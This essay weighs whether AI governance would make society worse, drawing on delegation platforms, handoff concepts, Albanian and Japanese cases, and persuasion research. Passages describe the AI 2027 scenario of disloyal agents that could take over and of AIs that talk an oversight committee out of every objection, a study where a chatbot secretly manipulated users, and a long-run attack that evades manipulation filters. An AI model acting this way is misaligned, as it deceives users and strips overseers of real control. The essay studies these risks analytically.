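# Would it be a downgrade for society if AI took over governance and human deliberation?

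## What would count as a downgrade

Governments and private citizens have begun to hand some of their thinking to artificial intelligence (AI). Fortune (2025) reported that a chatbot helped draft a $5.6 billion city budget in San José, California, and that the mayor was urging more of the city's nearly 7,000 employees to use such tools. Jacksonville, Florida, announced a pilot in which AI would analyse the budgets of three large departments, according to Jacksonville Today (2025). Officials in both cities still make the decisions, but AI could eventually take over both public decisions and the debate that precedes them. Some people expect this to bring wiser government, while others expect a downgrade, meaning a society worse than today's flawed one.

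A hypothetical town has to pass a budget and can afford to mend its flood wall or keep its swimming pool open, but not both. Each resident has an AI agent, a program that acts on their behalf, which once interviewed them about taxes and services and kept notes. The treasurer's AI writes a first draft. The residents' agents read it, send in opinions, propose amendments and rank the resulting versions. The top-ranked version closes the pool, and the council approves it in ten minutes. Residents get an email about what their agents argued for, but few open it.

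Much of this already exists. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents debate for absent users. An agent interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory file. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It posts an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the proposed statements. A voting rule then uses the rankings to select one winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the item most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one.

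That figure may make the town look worse than it would be. Low and Duys say in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, their plainer account of the project, that nobody bothers to check an agent when the outcome will change nothing. If a pool were really going to close, people might start checking their inboxes again.

### Deliberation, bubbles and echo chambers

Deliberation means weighing reasons, alone or together, to settle what is true or what to do. A jury deliberates, and so does a couple deciding whether to move house. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) says that its promise in politics has been legitimacy through reasoned public exchange. Governance means making, carrying out and revising decisions that bind a whole group, including members who disagree. Setting a tax rate and closing a pool are examples. Either can occur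 without the other, since the couple deliberates without governing anyone, and a parking rule that renews automatically every year is governance without deliberation.

By this definition, the agents in the town exchange text in place of people who might have deliberated, but do not deliberate themselves. Low and colleagues use the term "AI-delegated deliberation", but they too hold that the agents have no perspectives of their own and only convey the user's.

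In *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes between two terms that people ordinarily use interchangeably. In an epistemic bubble, outside voices are merely missing. Nguyen imagines someone whose whole social network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person will hear about every development in opera and ballet but may never learn that the country is sliding into fascism. Nobody has lied, and no single professor is to blame, because the gap is in the network as a whole.

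An echo chamber is a group or person that hears mainly from people who agree and has learned to distrust outsiders. One of Nguyen's examples is Pizzagate, in which members of an American online forum believed that a pizza restaurant housed a child-trafficking ring. One member, Edgar Welch, went in with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other members took this as evidence that Welch was a paid actor.

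Bubbles and echo chambers need different repairs. New information can burst a bubble, but inside an echo chamber it may strengthen the belief, because members have been told in advance that outsiders would say exactly this, and every denial makes the person who warned them look more reliable. If an agent in the town never mentions to a keen swimmer that the flood wall has cracked, a neighbour can tell him. But if the agent has spent two years telling him that the flood-wall campaigners are liars paid by a builder, he will dismiss the neighbour's report as another lie.

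Relying on an AI does not by itself put anyone in an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber. Nguyen points out that everyone depends on long chains of trust, and that even a climatologist who has processed the data personally must trust statisticians, chemists and the programmers of the analysis software. A community is an echo chamber when its members discredit outsiders for being outsiders, whatever their record.

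### The argument, step by step

The case for expecting a downgrade runs as follows.

1. People and institutions will delegate their thinking and their decisions to AI.
2. Their AIs will close them in with views they already hold.
3. People will then lose the means to notice and correct errors.
4. Existing institutions, for all their faults, keep those means.
5. So the new arrangement is worse.

Evidence could in principle settle each of the four premises, though the first three are forecasts and will stay uncertain for a while.

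Delegation is the most plausible, at least in a modest form. San José and Jacksonville have delegated drafting and analysis to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a more ambitious assistant that learns a citizen's political preferences and then advises on donations, candidates and ballot initiatives. Letting the assistant make those choices would go further. Kokotajlo (2026) calls this decision handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, meaning that AI systems in practice make the decisions even if a human formally approves them.

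The claim that AIs will close people in with their own views is shakier, and the Habermolt data suggest a somewhat different danger. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within a debate were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Opinions that agents wrote unsupervised averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of the latter. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions opened with the same phrase. If that pattern is general, residents would be closed in more by the underlying model's tendencies than by their own convictions, and agreement among agents would be weak evidence. To illustrate this problem, Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's image of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy.

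Whether people would then lose the means to correct errors depends heavily on whether AI agents only leave information out or teach their users whom to distrust. If they only leave information out, one leaflet through the door may be enough to correct an error, so showing that AIs produce bubbles does not show that errors will become hard to correct. The argument that they will is much stronger if agents teach distrust. The claim that existing institutions keep the means of correction also needs testing, because the record of councils, courts, elections and newspapers is mixed.

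Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Someone could accept them all and still prefer the town run by agents, because the agents make so few mistakes that correcting them hardly matters. The argument also needs a premise that its defenders tend to leave unstated, which is that better decisions cannot make up for losing the means of correction. Most of the argument's moral content is in this premise, since how much weight to give the ability to correct mistakes is a moral question, while how many mistakes the agents make is an empirical one.

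Whether a decision counts as an error can depend on one's values. Everyone would agree that getting the price of a pump wrong is an error, but closing the pool that poorer families use is an error only on some views of fairness, so people who disagree about fairness will also disagree about whether the closure needs correcting.

It is easy to confuse three questions: whether AI would make better decisions, whether people could still correct them, and whether it matters who decides. The argument above is only about correction. Claiming that AI would balance the budget more skilfully does not answer it, and neither does claiming that residents ought to rule themselves whatever the results.

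### Worse by what standard, for whom and for how long

Whether a change is a downgrade depends on the standard used, whose welfare counts, the period considered and what the change is compared with. Two people who choose these differently can disagree and both be right.

The town could judge its new arrangement by its results, such as dry cellars and low debt, by how easily residents can undo a bad decision, or by what taking part does for them. Low and Duys concede that much of the value of deliberation lies in the process, since people sharpen their views and build civic habits by arguing. They also concede that those skills may decay if people send an agent instead. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, leans the other way and finds it plausible that taking part in democracy is valuable only as a means to good decisions. If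 so, the town loses nothing valuable in itself by leaving residents out, as long as it still decides well.

Even a narrow standard for a downgrade can include two criteria that favor different methods. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a single group statement from the same opinions, across ten debates. Two language models scored each statement on how well it represented the participants and on whether a policymaker could act on it. Both judges rated the website's own voting method as the most representative, and a single AI call with an instruction to be specific as the most usable. The two criteria conflict because a sentence that names an actor and a deadline takes a position that some participants reject, while a sentence that everyone can accept tends to be vague. The size of the trade-off remains uncertain because the judges disagreed widely about how much representativeness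 the specific version lost, and no human participants scored the statements.

The choice of group can change the answer as much as the choice of standard. An AI agent that attends council meetings for residents would be a gain for a night-shift nurse who has never been free to go, but would reduce the influence of the dozen residents who attend every meeting. Officials in Rochester Hills, Michigan, had that imbalance in mind when they introduced a chatbot to answer residents' questions about the city's 300-page budget. The chief financial officer wanted to hear from more than the "vocal minority" who come to every meeting, and the city received hundreds of comments within weeks, as Smart Cities Dive reported from a case study by the software's vendor.

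Bentham's Bulldog would also count digital minds, expecting them to make up nearly all sentient beings in the future. On that view, a comparison that counts only humans leaves out almost everyone with something at stake. For a reader who doubts that software can have interests, adding digital minds barely changes the comparison. Evidence on how well AI drafts budgets won't help settle this disagreement about whose interests count.

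Whether AI governance counts as a downgrade may depend on when it is judged. Bentham's Bulldog notes that for a period in chess, a human working with an engine could do better than a stronger engine alone, but that advantage did not last. The town's first AI budget may be its best, because residents who have argued over twenty earlier budgets still know what to look for, or its worst, if the systems improve faster than the residents forget. The length of the experiment matters too, because a bad decade that ends with AIs returning decisions to people differs from a bad arrangement that nobody can leave. Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, thinks such a return is likely enough that human institutions should stay in place in the meantime.

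### Compared with what

The baseline is the human arrangement with which AI government is compared, and it is the easiest of the four to leave unstated. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized a "nirvana approach" to public policy, in which critics compare a real, imperfect institution with an ideal one. He wanted them to compare real institutions with each other, as Conversable Economist (2021) recounts. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, finds a clear example of the nirvana approach in a paper Demsetz himself had published two years earlier.

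Both critics and enthusiasts of AI governance are prone to comparing a flawed version of one option with an ideal version of the other. Critics compare a clumsy chatbot with a town meeting where everyone listens, while enthusiasts compare the council they actually have with a wise, well-tested machine that nobody has built yet.

Three baselines are realistic enough to use. The first is today's institutions as they are, with tired councillors and thin attendance. The second is what those institutions are becoming, which may be better or worse. The research group Forethought sees great potential for AI to improve people's grasp of what is true, but also ways it could make the world harder to understand without anyone intending harm. It describes feedback loops that could carry society a long way in either direction. The third baseline is human institutions that use AI as an aid but keep the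 decision for themselves, as Rochester Hills did.

Invented figures for the town show how much the choice matters. In this example, the standard is the number of serious budget errors that remain after a year, and the group is the residents. The council is getting worse because its members have started to approve AI drafts they have no time to read.

| Arrangement | Errors it makes | Errors it catches | Errors that remain |
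|---|---|---|---|
| Council as it is today | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Council where it is heading | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Council with AI as an aid | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Residents' AIs decide | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Whether government by the same residents' AIs counts as a downgrade depends on what it is compared with. It is an improvement on today's council, with three remaining errors instead of four, and a large improvement on the council's likely future. It is a downgrade from a council that uses AI well.

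The table also shows why the unspoken moral premise matters. Today's council catches six of ten errors and the AIs catch one of four. Correction has weakened, as the argument predicts, but the town ends the year with three errors instead of four. Anyone who calls that a downgrade from today's council must value correction for more than the errors it removes in a single year. One reason to do so is that the figures can change. If after a decade no resident can read a budget and that one error is no longer caught, four errors will remain, as many as under today's council.

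The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A council that could buy a good budgeting aid this year should compare full AI government with humans using that aid, not only with its current muddle. Bentham's Bulldog, writing about the far future, expects human control to go badly by default and concludes that a handoff "must only beat the alternative". In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues that using AI only as an aid will become less appealing once AI judgement is clearly superior, since giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve them. This argument assumes that people can tell when AI judgement has become superior, which is harder with budgets than with chess, where games have a clear result.

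## When a decision has been handed to AI

The council in the imaginary town still votes on its budget, so formally it has delegated nothing. Testing the premise that people will delegate their decisions to AI therefore requires a way to tell when a formal power no longer affects what is decided.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes decision handoff from trust handoff in his March 2026 draft essay *Types of Handoff to AIs*. In a trust handoff, AI systems are able to seriously harm the people who rely on them, and those people trust them not to.

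### Trust, decisions and the vizier

Both kinds of handoff can be small, as in Kokotajlo's own examples from programming. He made a trust handoff when he let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, write most of a codebase, although Anthropic's security tests indicated that the model could have planted weaknesses he would never notice. He then made a decision handoff when he stopped deciding how the program should be organised. He gave the tool a general goal and accepted whatever it suggested unless he could tell within two seconds that the suggestion was absurd.

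His large-scale examples come from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he co-wrote. By September 2027 in the story, many thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 are running in a leading company's data centres. They have helped build the company's network security, they advise its leaders, and they are now designing their own successor. If they turn out to be disloyal, the company will be ruined and the AIs may end up controlling the world. But executives and politicians still argue and give orders, and the AIs still obey, so people are relying on the AIs' loyalty while still making the decisions themselves.

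In the story's more hopeful ending, decisions also pass to the AIs in July 2028. A human Oversight Committee still commands the American AIs, but they have negotiated and carried out a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart on their own. The committee doesn't object. Whenever it objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why it was wrong, and it changed its mind.

Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who lets a grand vizier run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, and nobody has to overrule him. But an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or ban a new religion should study the vizier's mind and ignore the king's.

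The comparison suggests a test for a handoff, which is how often the council accepts AI recommendations it would not have reached unaided. The overall acceptance rate would mislead. Suppose the town's council votes on 100 recommendations in a year and changes two. If the councillors would have reached 90 of the same conclusions unaided, those 90 votes are not evidence of a handoff, because a good clerk also drafts what the boss wants. On the other ten, the council and the AI would have differed. If both changes were among those ten, the council accepted eight recommendations it would not have reached itself. Measuring this would require recording what councillors thought before they saw the recommendations, and few councils are likely to do that.

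One reason Kokotajlo gives for distinguishing between handing AI trust and handing it decisions is tactical. People who favour rapid automation can deflect criticism by promising that a human will always be in the loop, and the distinction lets a critic reply that this still hands over trust. Another reason is that an honest AI can be a bad ruler. He imagines a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. A candidate who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal may still have different values or a greater appetite for risk, and may take the organisation in a direction the board didn't want.

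Handing decisions to AIs without trusting them is harder to picture. The AIs would make every important choice while other AIs and human monitors watched them so well that they could not seize power even if they tried. Kokotajlo therefore expects people to hand over trust before decisions. He also expects powerful people to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and decisions too late, long after human approval has become mostly a delay. He says he isn't confident of this.

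One commenter on the draft added the case of a president who makes every decision alone but works from briefings and analyses that an AI wrote. The commenter called this "epistemic handoff" and thought it began to look like decision handoff in disguise.

This case matters most for deliberation, and a voting record wouldn't reveal it. Suppose the town's council receives three plans for the flood wall, all from the treasurer's AI, which has left out a cheaper fourth. The councillors argue for hours, reject the AI's favourite and choose another. They made the final choice, but the AI decided which plans they could choose from. Human civil servants have always had some of this power over ministers, so the fact that the council relied on a briefing proves little by itself. It matters more whether anyone else could tell the councillors about the fourth plan.

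### Whether the terms are too slippery

Another commenter in the same thread doubted that either term has a definite meaning. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and the board spends little time watching them. By Kokotajlo's definition, the board seems to have handed its trust to the staff. The commenter found this description odd because employees have such strong incentives not to destroy the company. The same applies to a whole society, where workers acting together could expropriate the shareholders.

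The draft also seems inconsistent about AIs that monitor one another. It describes a set of AIs from different companies, all monitoring one another, as the mild end of trust handoff, but elsewhere suggests that such a scheme might let people avoid trust handoff altogether. The commenter feared that this vagueness would let someone claim that a very risky handoff is inevitable, retreat under pressure to the easily defended claim that AIs running an economy could take over if they all coordinated, and then return to the first claim as if they had defended it.

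Kokotajlo liked the comparison with workers, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal, and asked for better terms. He did not accept that the concepts were unfalsifiable, but he agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure. The commenter suggested asking instead how much oversight there is, how carefully people have designed the checks, and whether one AI holds power or several competing ones do.

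The objection is a bigger problem for trust handoff than for decision handoff. Whether AIs "could" do serious harm depends on how many would have to act together, and the definition doesn't specify a number. A company survives partly because its employees want different things and would struggle to organise its ruin in secret. That protection would be weaker if the employees were copies of one model. With decision handoff, we can at least observe whose views best predict the outcome. Both terms are still useful if we don't expect to identify the exact day a handoff happened.

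### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as his minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services with state money. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Rama said it would now manage and award every public tender, and that tenders would be completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of who would supervise it, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*.

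The title had no legal force. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2025) pointed out that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be human, and called the appointment a clever marketing ploy. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes Rama as saying that his government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, only the work that it does better than people, such as processing data quickly. That contradicts the promise that Diella would award every tender, because awarding a tender is a final decision.

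Parliament hardly discussed the plan. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted over Rama's presentation until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). But the opposition had a serious question about whether the police would arrest the programmer, or someone else, if the AI minister made a mistake or let a fraud through.

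More than a year later, Diella's role in running tenders is still mostly a plan. In March 2026 Rama said the procurement reform should be complete by 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). In August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports that Rama responded to suspicions that Diella was inactive by saying that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had approved them, and that the state was ready to start building the system.

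In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer had to collect paperwork, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. This would give AI a much smaller role than awarding every tender. But Rama still has the larger ambition, and said at a forum in Paris that he very much hoped for a procurement process carried out entirely by AI, as Java News' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports.

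Rama has announced a second AI, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on procurement. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he expects losing bidders to want to check every page at first, and he promises that anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and audit it by hand. This would be a real safeguard if it works as he describes, but his promise covers only inspecting an award, not overturning it.

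The case also exposes a gap in the idea of trust handoff, which covers whether the AI would betray the people who rely on it but not whether its operators would. Albanians have had more reason to ask about the operators, who might have cousins to favour even though Diella, as its avatar told parliament, has none. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. As of August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The investigation therefore does not show that anyone tampered with the system, but it does show why an opposition member of parliament, Jorida Tabaku, told El País that AI in dishonest hands could become a black box that centralises power.

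So far, people have done the visible work against high-level corruption. Two months after Diella joined the cabinet, the special prosecutors asked for the deputy prime minister to be suspended over alleged violations in public tenders, and in February 2026 the Constitutional Court barred the deputy prime minister from her duties. Rama criticised the ruling. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, thinks it is too early to judge Diella. He says its purpose is to detect irregularities among bidders and check whether they qualify. His caution is fair, but it also means nobody can yet cite Diella as proof that AI government works.

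A less famous Albanian use of AI may have gone further. To join the European Union (EU), Albania must bring its laws into line with the EU's, and Rama says AI is speeding up the work. He says Croatia needed seven years and many translators, drafters and lawyers. As Rama noted, Albania has little freedom over the content of these rules because the EU sets them. But drafters still choose the wording, which can decide court cases. Whether Albania has handed those choices to AI depends on how closely its lawyers read the drafts and how often they change them.

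### A Japanese party's AI leader

A small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, made a similar announcement in the same month as Rama. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor, had founded it in January 2025. All 42 of its candidates lost in the Tokyo assembly election that June, all ten lost in the upper house election in July, and Ishimaru left. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student of AI at Kyoto University, won the contest to replace him. He announced only after the members had elected him that the new leader would be an AI, represented by a chatbot penguin (Lau and Asada, *AI have a dream?*).

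Accounts of the penguin's powers differ. Ukrainian News' *Japanese party plans to appoint AI in form of penguin*, drawing on CNN, says the AI would make all the key decisions, with Okumura as its assistant because the law requires a human representative. TRT World's *Japan political party turns to AI leadership after founder quits* says the AI would decide matters such as how to divide the party's resources, but would not dictate members' political activities. Okumura had not yet settled when or how the AI would start. The party had no policy platform and let its members set their own agendas, so even a complete handoff of the leadership would have transferred little power.

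Half a year later the party was still voting on whether to invest in developing the AI. Aya Yoshida, who had run for the party in the February 2026 lower house election and lost, staked her position on the party voting against the investment. She announced her departure in March, which suggests that the party voted to invest. J-CAST's *「再生の道」元衆院選候補、吉田綾氏が離党を表明 「AI党首」に違和感、「責任の所在がどうしても曖昧に」* (2026) reports that she kept feeling an AI leader would make it unclear who was responsible, and that she wanted to choose a path where she bore responsibility herself.

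Her worry matches the Albanian opposition's question about whom to arrest. A reader of Kokotajlo's draft also asked where accountability fitted into a scheme that covered only trust and decisions. When a human signs and an AI chooses, voters can punish the person who signed, but the AI can stay in place and the next decision may come out no differently.

Yoshida could also still refuse by voting against the money, explaining why in public and leaving the party. An ordinary citizen has fewer ways to leave a state than a member has to leave a party.

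### Whether voters want it

Elections provide a little evidence about whether people would accept AI rulers. An opinion article in TRT World describes two AI candidates that ran in 2018 and drew a couple of thousand votes each. Alice ran for president of Russia under a slogan about being the president who knows you best, and Michihito Matsuda came third in the race for mayor of Tama, in Tokyo. A couple of thousand votes is a tiny share in a Russian presidential election but a more substantial one in a local race. The totals don't show how many of these voters wanted an AI in charge and how many were amused or fed up with the other candidates.

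Yoshida's defeat in February 2026 is even weaker evidence of what voters think about AI in government, because her party had been losing everywhere before it mentioned an AI. A vote for an AI candidate is also only a choice among the names on one ballot, so someone could happily cast it and still want humans to run the courts, or refuse to and still prefer an algorithm to a corrupt procurement office.

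Voters can also bring AI into government without electing one, by relying on it to decide how to vote. Nobuyuki Fukushima, a four-term Japanese member of parliament who lost his seat in the same February election, asks whether voters who leave their judgement to AI still hold sovereignty, or whether it has passed to the AI. He raised the question in an interview with the journalist 菅沼 (2026), *デニーン「リベラリズムの失敗」にヒントがある 福島伸享氏が提唱する新しい政治システムとは*. Fukushima has a motive to doubt the election because he lost, and he offers an argument but no figures on how many voters relied on AI or how heavily.

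Still, his question extends the case of the president and the briefings to the whole electorate. Each voter marks the ballot alone and in secret, so the legal form of democracy is intact. But if most voters got their view of the candidates from an AI, an outsider trying to predict the result would learn more by questioning the AI than by questioning the voters. This arrangement would have come about without a minister proposing it or a parliament approving it. Any voter could opt out by reading something else, but one person doing so would hardly change the outcome.

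### How much has been delegated

These cases support the argument's first premise less than the headlines suggest. Albania gave an AI the title of minister but has yet to show it awarding contracts. Path to Rebirth was still arguing over the development money six months after it gave an AI the title of leader. In both cases, the law kept a human in the formal post, and the AI had much less authority than its sponsors had announced.

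Delegation has gone further in places where nobody announced that AI was being given power. Albanian officials use AI to speed up the rewriting of the country's laws, and a chatbot helped draft San José's city budget. Officials still make the final decision in these cases, but they may be using AI well or simply approving whatever it produces. The vizier test is hard to run from outside because officials sign the result in both cases.

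The lack of proven cases in which decisions have been handed to AI is weak evidence that there are none. A government that appoints an AI minister announces it, but an overworked department that has stopped reading its AI-written drafts tells nobody and may not have noticed. Public cases therefore overrepresent showy delegation and underrepresent delegation by habit, which is what the argument is mostly about.

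The premise is more plausible as a forecast. Rama wants procurement run wholly by AI, and Okumura wanted an AI to divide up his party's resources, so at least some people with power are willing to hand decisions over once the systems are ready. A clear case of handing over a decision would be officials signing a contract with the bidder an AI ranked first, even though they would have chosen another and could not say why the AI was right.

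## How AI filters could cut people off from one another

An AI that decides nothing can still shape a decision by controlling which arguments reach the people who make it. The second premise of the case for a downgrade is that AIs will keep people from hearing views they don't already hold. This could happen through flattery, which researchers have studied in experiments. But a loyal AI that never flattered anyone could have the same effect just by protecting its user from manipulation. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano argued about this possibility online in 2021. Dai was a computer engineer who had proposed an early digital currency, and Christiano was a researcher on alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its developers and users intend.

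The worry depends on AI being very persuasive, which was mostly speculation in 2021. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). AIs and humans argued for British policy positions in text conversations with strangers, who rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AIs still moved listeners 4.6 points further. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

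When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites theoretical work and simulations suggesting that the cost of reaching people and the difficulty of changing their minds will limit the damage. People may need protection from AI persuasion, but it is too early to say how much.

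### The exchange between Dai and Christiano

Christiano published a story in which AI systems run most of the economy and people slowly lose control of it. Dai asked what stopped the story's nations, parties and individuals from driving one another mad with AI-written propaganda. Christiano replied that the AIs in the story still defended their users well enough that most people never saw hostile content. Dai wondered how that could work unless people retreated into a bubble of trusted humans and AIs and blocked everyone else.

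Christiano described several defences. He would ignore most messages from strangers, because human attention would be worth much more than it is now. An AI filter would tell him what effect a message was meant to have. Such filters read messages before a person does and block, rank or comment on them. Anyone who wanted his attention would usually have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. This would deter attackers even if filters missed most attacks. If the deposit were $100 and the chance of detection were one in twenty, an attacker would lose an average of $5 per message. Christiano compared the problem to computer security. It did not seem especially hard to him in principle, but he thought civilisation might still fail to cope with it.

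Dai described an attack that could get past the filter. Suppose an attacker tells an AI assistant to write to Christiano for years, in the attacker's name, until he adopts some ideology and starts spreading it. The assistant avoids anything a filter would flag, so every message looks like ordinary conversation about right and wrong. The one way Dai could think of to catch this was for Christiano's filter to model what the real Wei Dai would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had already compromised Dai.

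But people who think for themselves also reach unusual conclusions. Dai imagined changing his mind about a moral question and wanting to tell Christiano. His own AI might warn him that the message would make Christiano's filter more suspicious and more likely to block him, and ask whether he still wanted to send it. If enough people decided to keep quiet, moral progress would depend more on what filters expected and let through than on what people thought. A bad filter might also be impossible to repair, because nobody could tell someone trying to improve it from an attacker trying to weaken it.

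Christiano imagined a filter that would judge a message's likely effects instead of whether its sender was compromised. To choose a manipulative message, an attacker has to predict that it will lead the reader into error, and an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. This is clearest when the attacker generates many messages and picks the one most likely to work. The filter could then respond to the particular problem, for example by explaining the mistake in a misleading claim or helping the user stick to a policy on threats.

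Dai answered that in philosophy, the person and the AI may both be unable to find the mistake. An engineer can test a false claim about a pump, but there is no agreement on which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true moral conclusions, so everyone could miss the flaw in a bad argument that sounds excellent.

At this point Christiano said he had misunderstood the attack. He had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business, rather than working together on hard questions while some of them sabotaged the work. He still expected a capable filter to detect, after a few messages, that errors kept pushing in the same direction. But he accepted that the filter might detect that a message favoured a conclusion without being able to distinguish manipulation from good reasoning. The filter has no access to the other natural replies that the attacker generated and discarded.

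Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depended on things that other people knew but the user and their AI did not. But that covers much of deliberation, since people consult their neighbours largely to learn things they don't know. His reply is strong for factual claims that a filter can check, but much weaker for the moral arguments Dai had in mind.

### The price of protection

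Christiano also worked through a simple case, without numbers, in which an AI tries to estimate what its user would conclude after ideal reflection. The AI can't observe that, so it uses the user's conclusions after real discussions as evidence. Invented numbers show what happens when some of those discussions are manipulative.

In the imaginary town, the keen swimmer's AI tries to predict whether he would accept, after ideal reflection, that the town owes more to its future residents than to its present swimmers. The claim counts as true if he would. The AI initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true.

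Suppose that honest discussion leads him to endorse such a claim 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, he would endorse 70 true and 30 false, so his endorsement raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 70%. Now suppose a manipulative message leads him to endorse 95 of the true claims and 85 of the false ones. His endorsement is then weak evidence, and should raise the probability only to 95 out of 180, or about 53%.

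Suppose the filter has no data on which kind of discussion took place and treats the two as equally likely. Pooling the cases gives 165 endorsements of true claims and 115 of false ones, so the estimate rises to about 59%.

| What the filter assumes | Probability after he endorses the claim | Probability after he rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The discussion was honest | 70% | 30% |
| The discussion was manipulative | 53% | 25% |
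| One chance in two of manipulation | 59% | 29% |
| One chance in ten of manipulation | 67% | 30% |

The row for known manipulation illustrates Christiano's main result, that an attacker cannot push the AI's estimate in a predictable direction if the AI knows everything the attacker knows. The swimmer endorses the claim 90% of the time, which raises the estimate slightly to 53%, and rejects it 10% of the time, which lowers it sharply to 25%. The average is 50%, where it began. But the attacker has done some damage, because the swimmer's opinion now contains much less information.

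When the filter can't distinguish honest discussion from manipulation, protecting people from manipulation also weakens the influence of honest speakers. Their discussion should have raised the estimate to 70%, but it reaches only 59%. That is the correct estimate given what the filter can observe, so the 11-point gap isn't due to a fault in the filter. Trusting everyone would also cause an error, because the estimate would rise to 70% after a manipulative discussion, when it should be 53%.

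The filter also discounts his endorsement heavily but gives his rejection full weight, because manipulated people nearly always endorse. If he accepts the claim, the estimated probability that someone manipulated him rises from 50% to 64%, and if he rejects it, the estimate falls to 17%. On average, the estimate falls to 44% after an honest discussion and rises to 56% after a manipulative one.

This lopsidedness depends on the assumption that attackers push only in favour of the claim. If equally strong attackers also pushed against it, the filter would discount rejections too, and the swimmer's AI would learn little from either answer. But when most of the suspected manipulation favours new ideas, the filter will still protect the swimmer's old opinions, even if it is not biased towards them.

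The effect grows when people learn from one another. Suppose the AI also counts the conclusions the swimmer's friends reach in their own discussions. If it treats those discussions as certainly honest, three endorsements raise the claim's probability from 50% to 93%. If each discussion has an even chance of being manipulative, it takes seven endorsements to reach 93%. If the AI allows for the possibility that a single attacker wrote to all the friends, three endorsements raise the probability only to 65%. A good new argument could still spread through such a society, but slowly, and coordinated support would make it look worse.

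This is the central worry about echo chambers. Nguyen describes an echo chamber as a group whose members discredit outsiders whatever their record. A filter that treats every stranger as having an even chance of being a manipulator comes close to doing the same, even if nobody designed it to defend a belief. A filter that takes a stranger's record into account would not be an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, and honest speakers would lose less. If it put the chance of manipulation at one in ten, they would lose 3 points instead of 11. Much of the disagreement between Dai and Christiano is therefore about how well filters can distinguish honest speakers from attackers.

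Deposits could help a little, because a stranger who risks money is more credible. But someone must decide afterwards whether the message did harm. If the message was a moral argument, they would face Dai's problem again, because nobody can identify the error. Deposits would also silence honest people who couldn't afford them, unless the sums were tiny or a charity paid.

A gentler filter could let every message through and add a comment. In a related online discussion, one participant imagined an AI that would point out when a letter was one-sided and mention that there were persuasive counterarguments. Another replied that the AI's counterarguments might persuade people of something false. Friends might then stop sending each other arguments, for fear that the recipient's AI would talk the recipient into the opposite view.

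### What early filters can do

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a system close to the filter Christiano described. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful conclusion. About half saw labels that identified manipulative replies, explained the tactic and named the hidden motive it might serve. People without labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, while those with labels moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

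The labels were reliable because the chatbot had to choose a manipulation tactic before writing each reply, and the labelling system could read that choice. A real filter would have only the text. When Smith and colleagues tested detection from text alone on 100 replies, an AI classifier hardly agreed with two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

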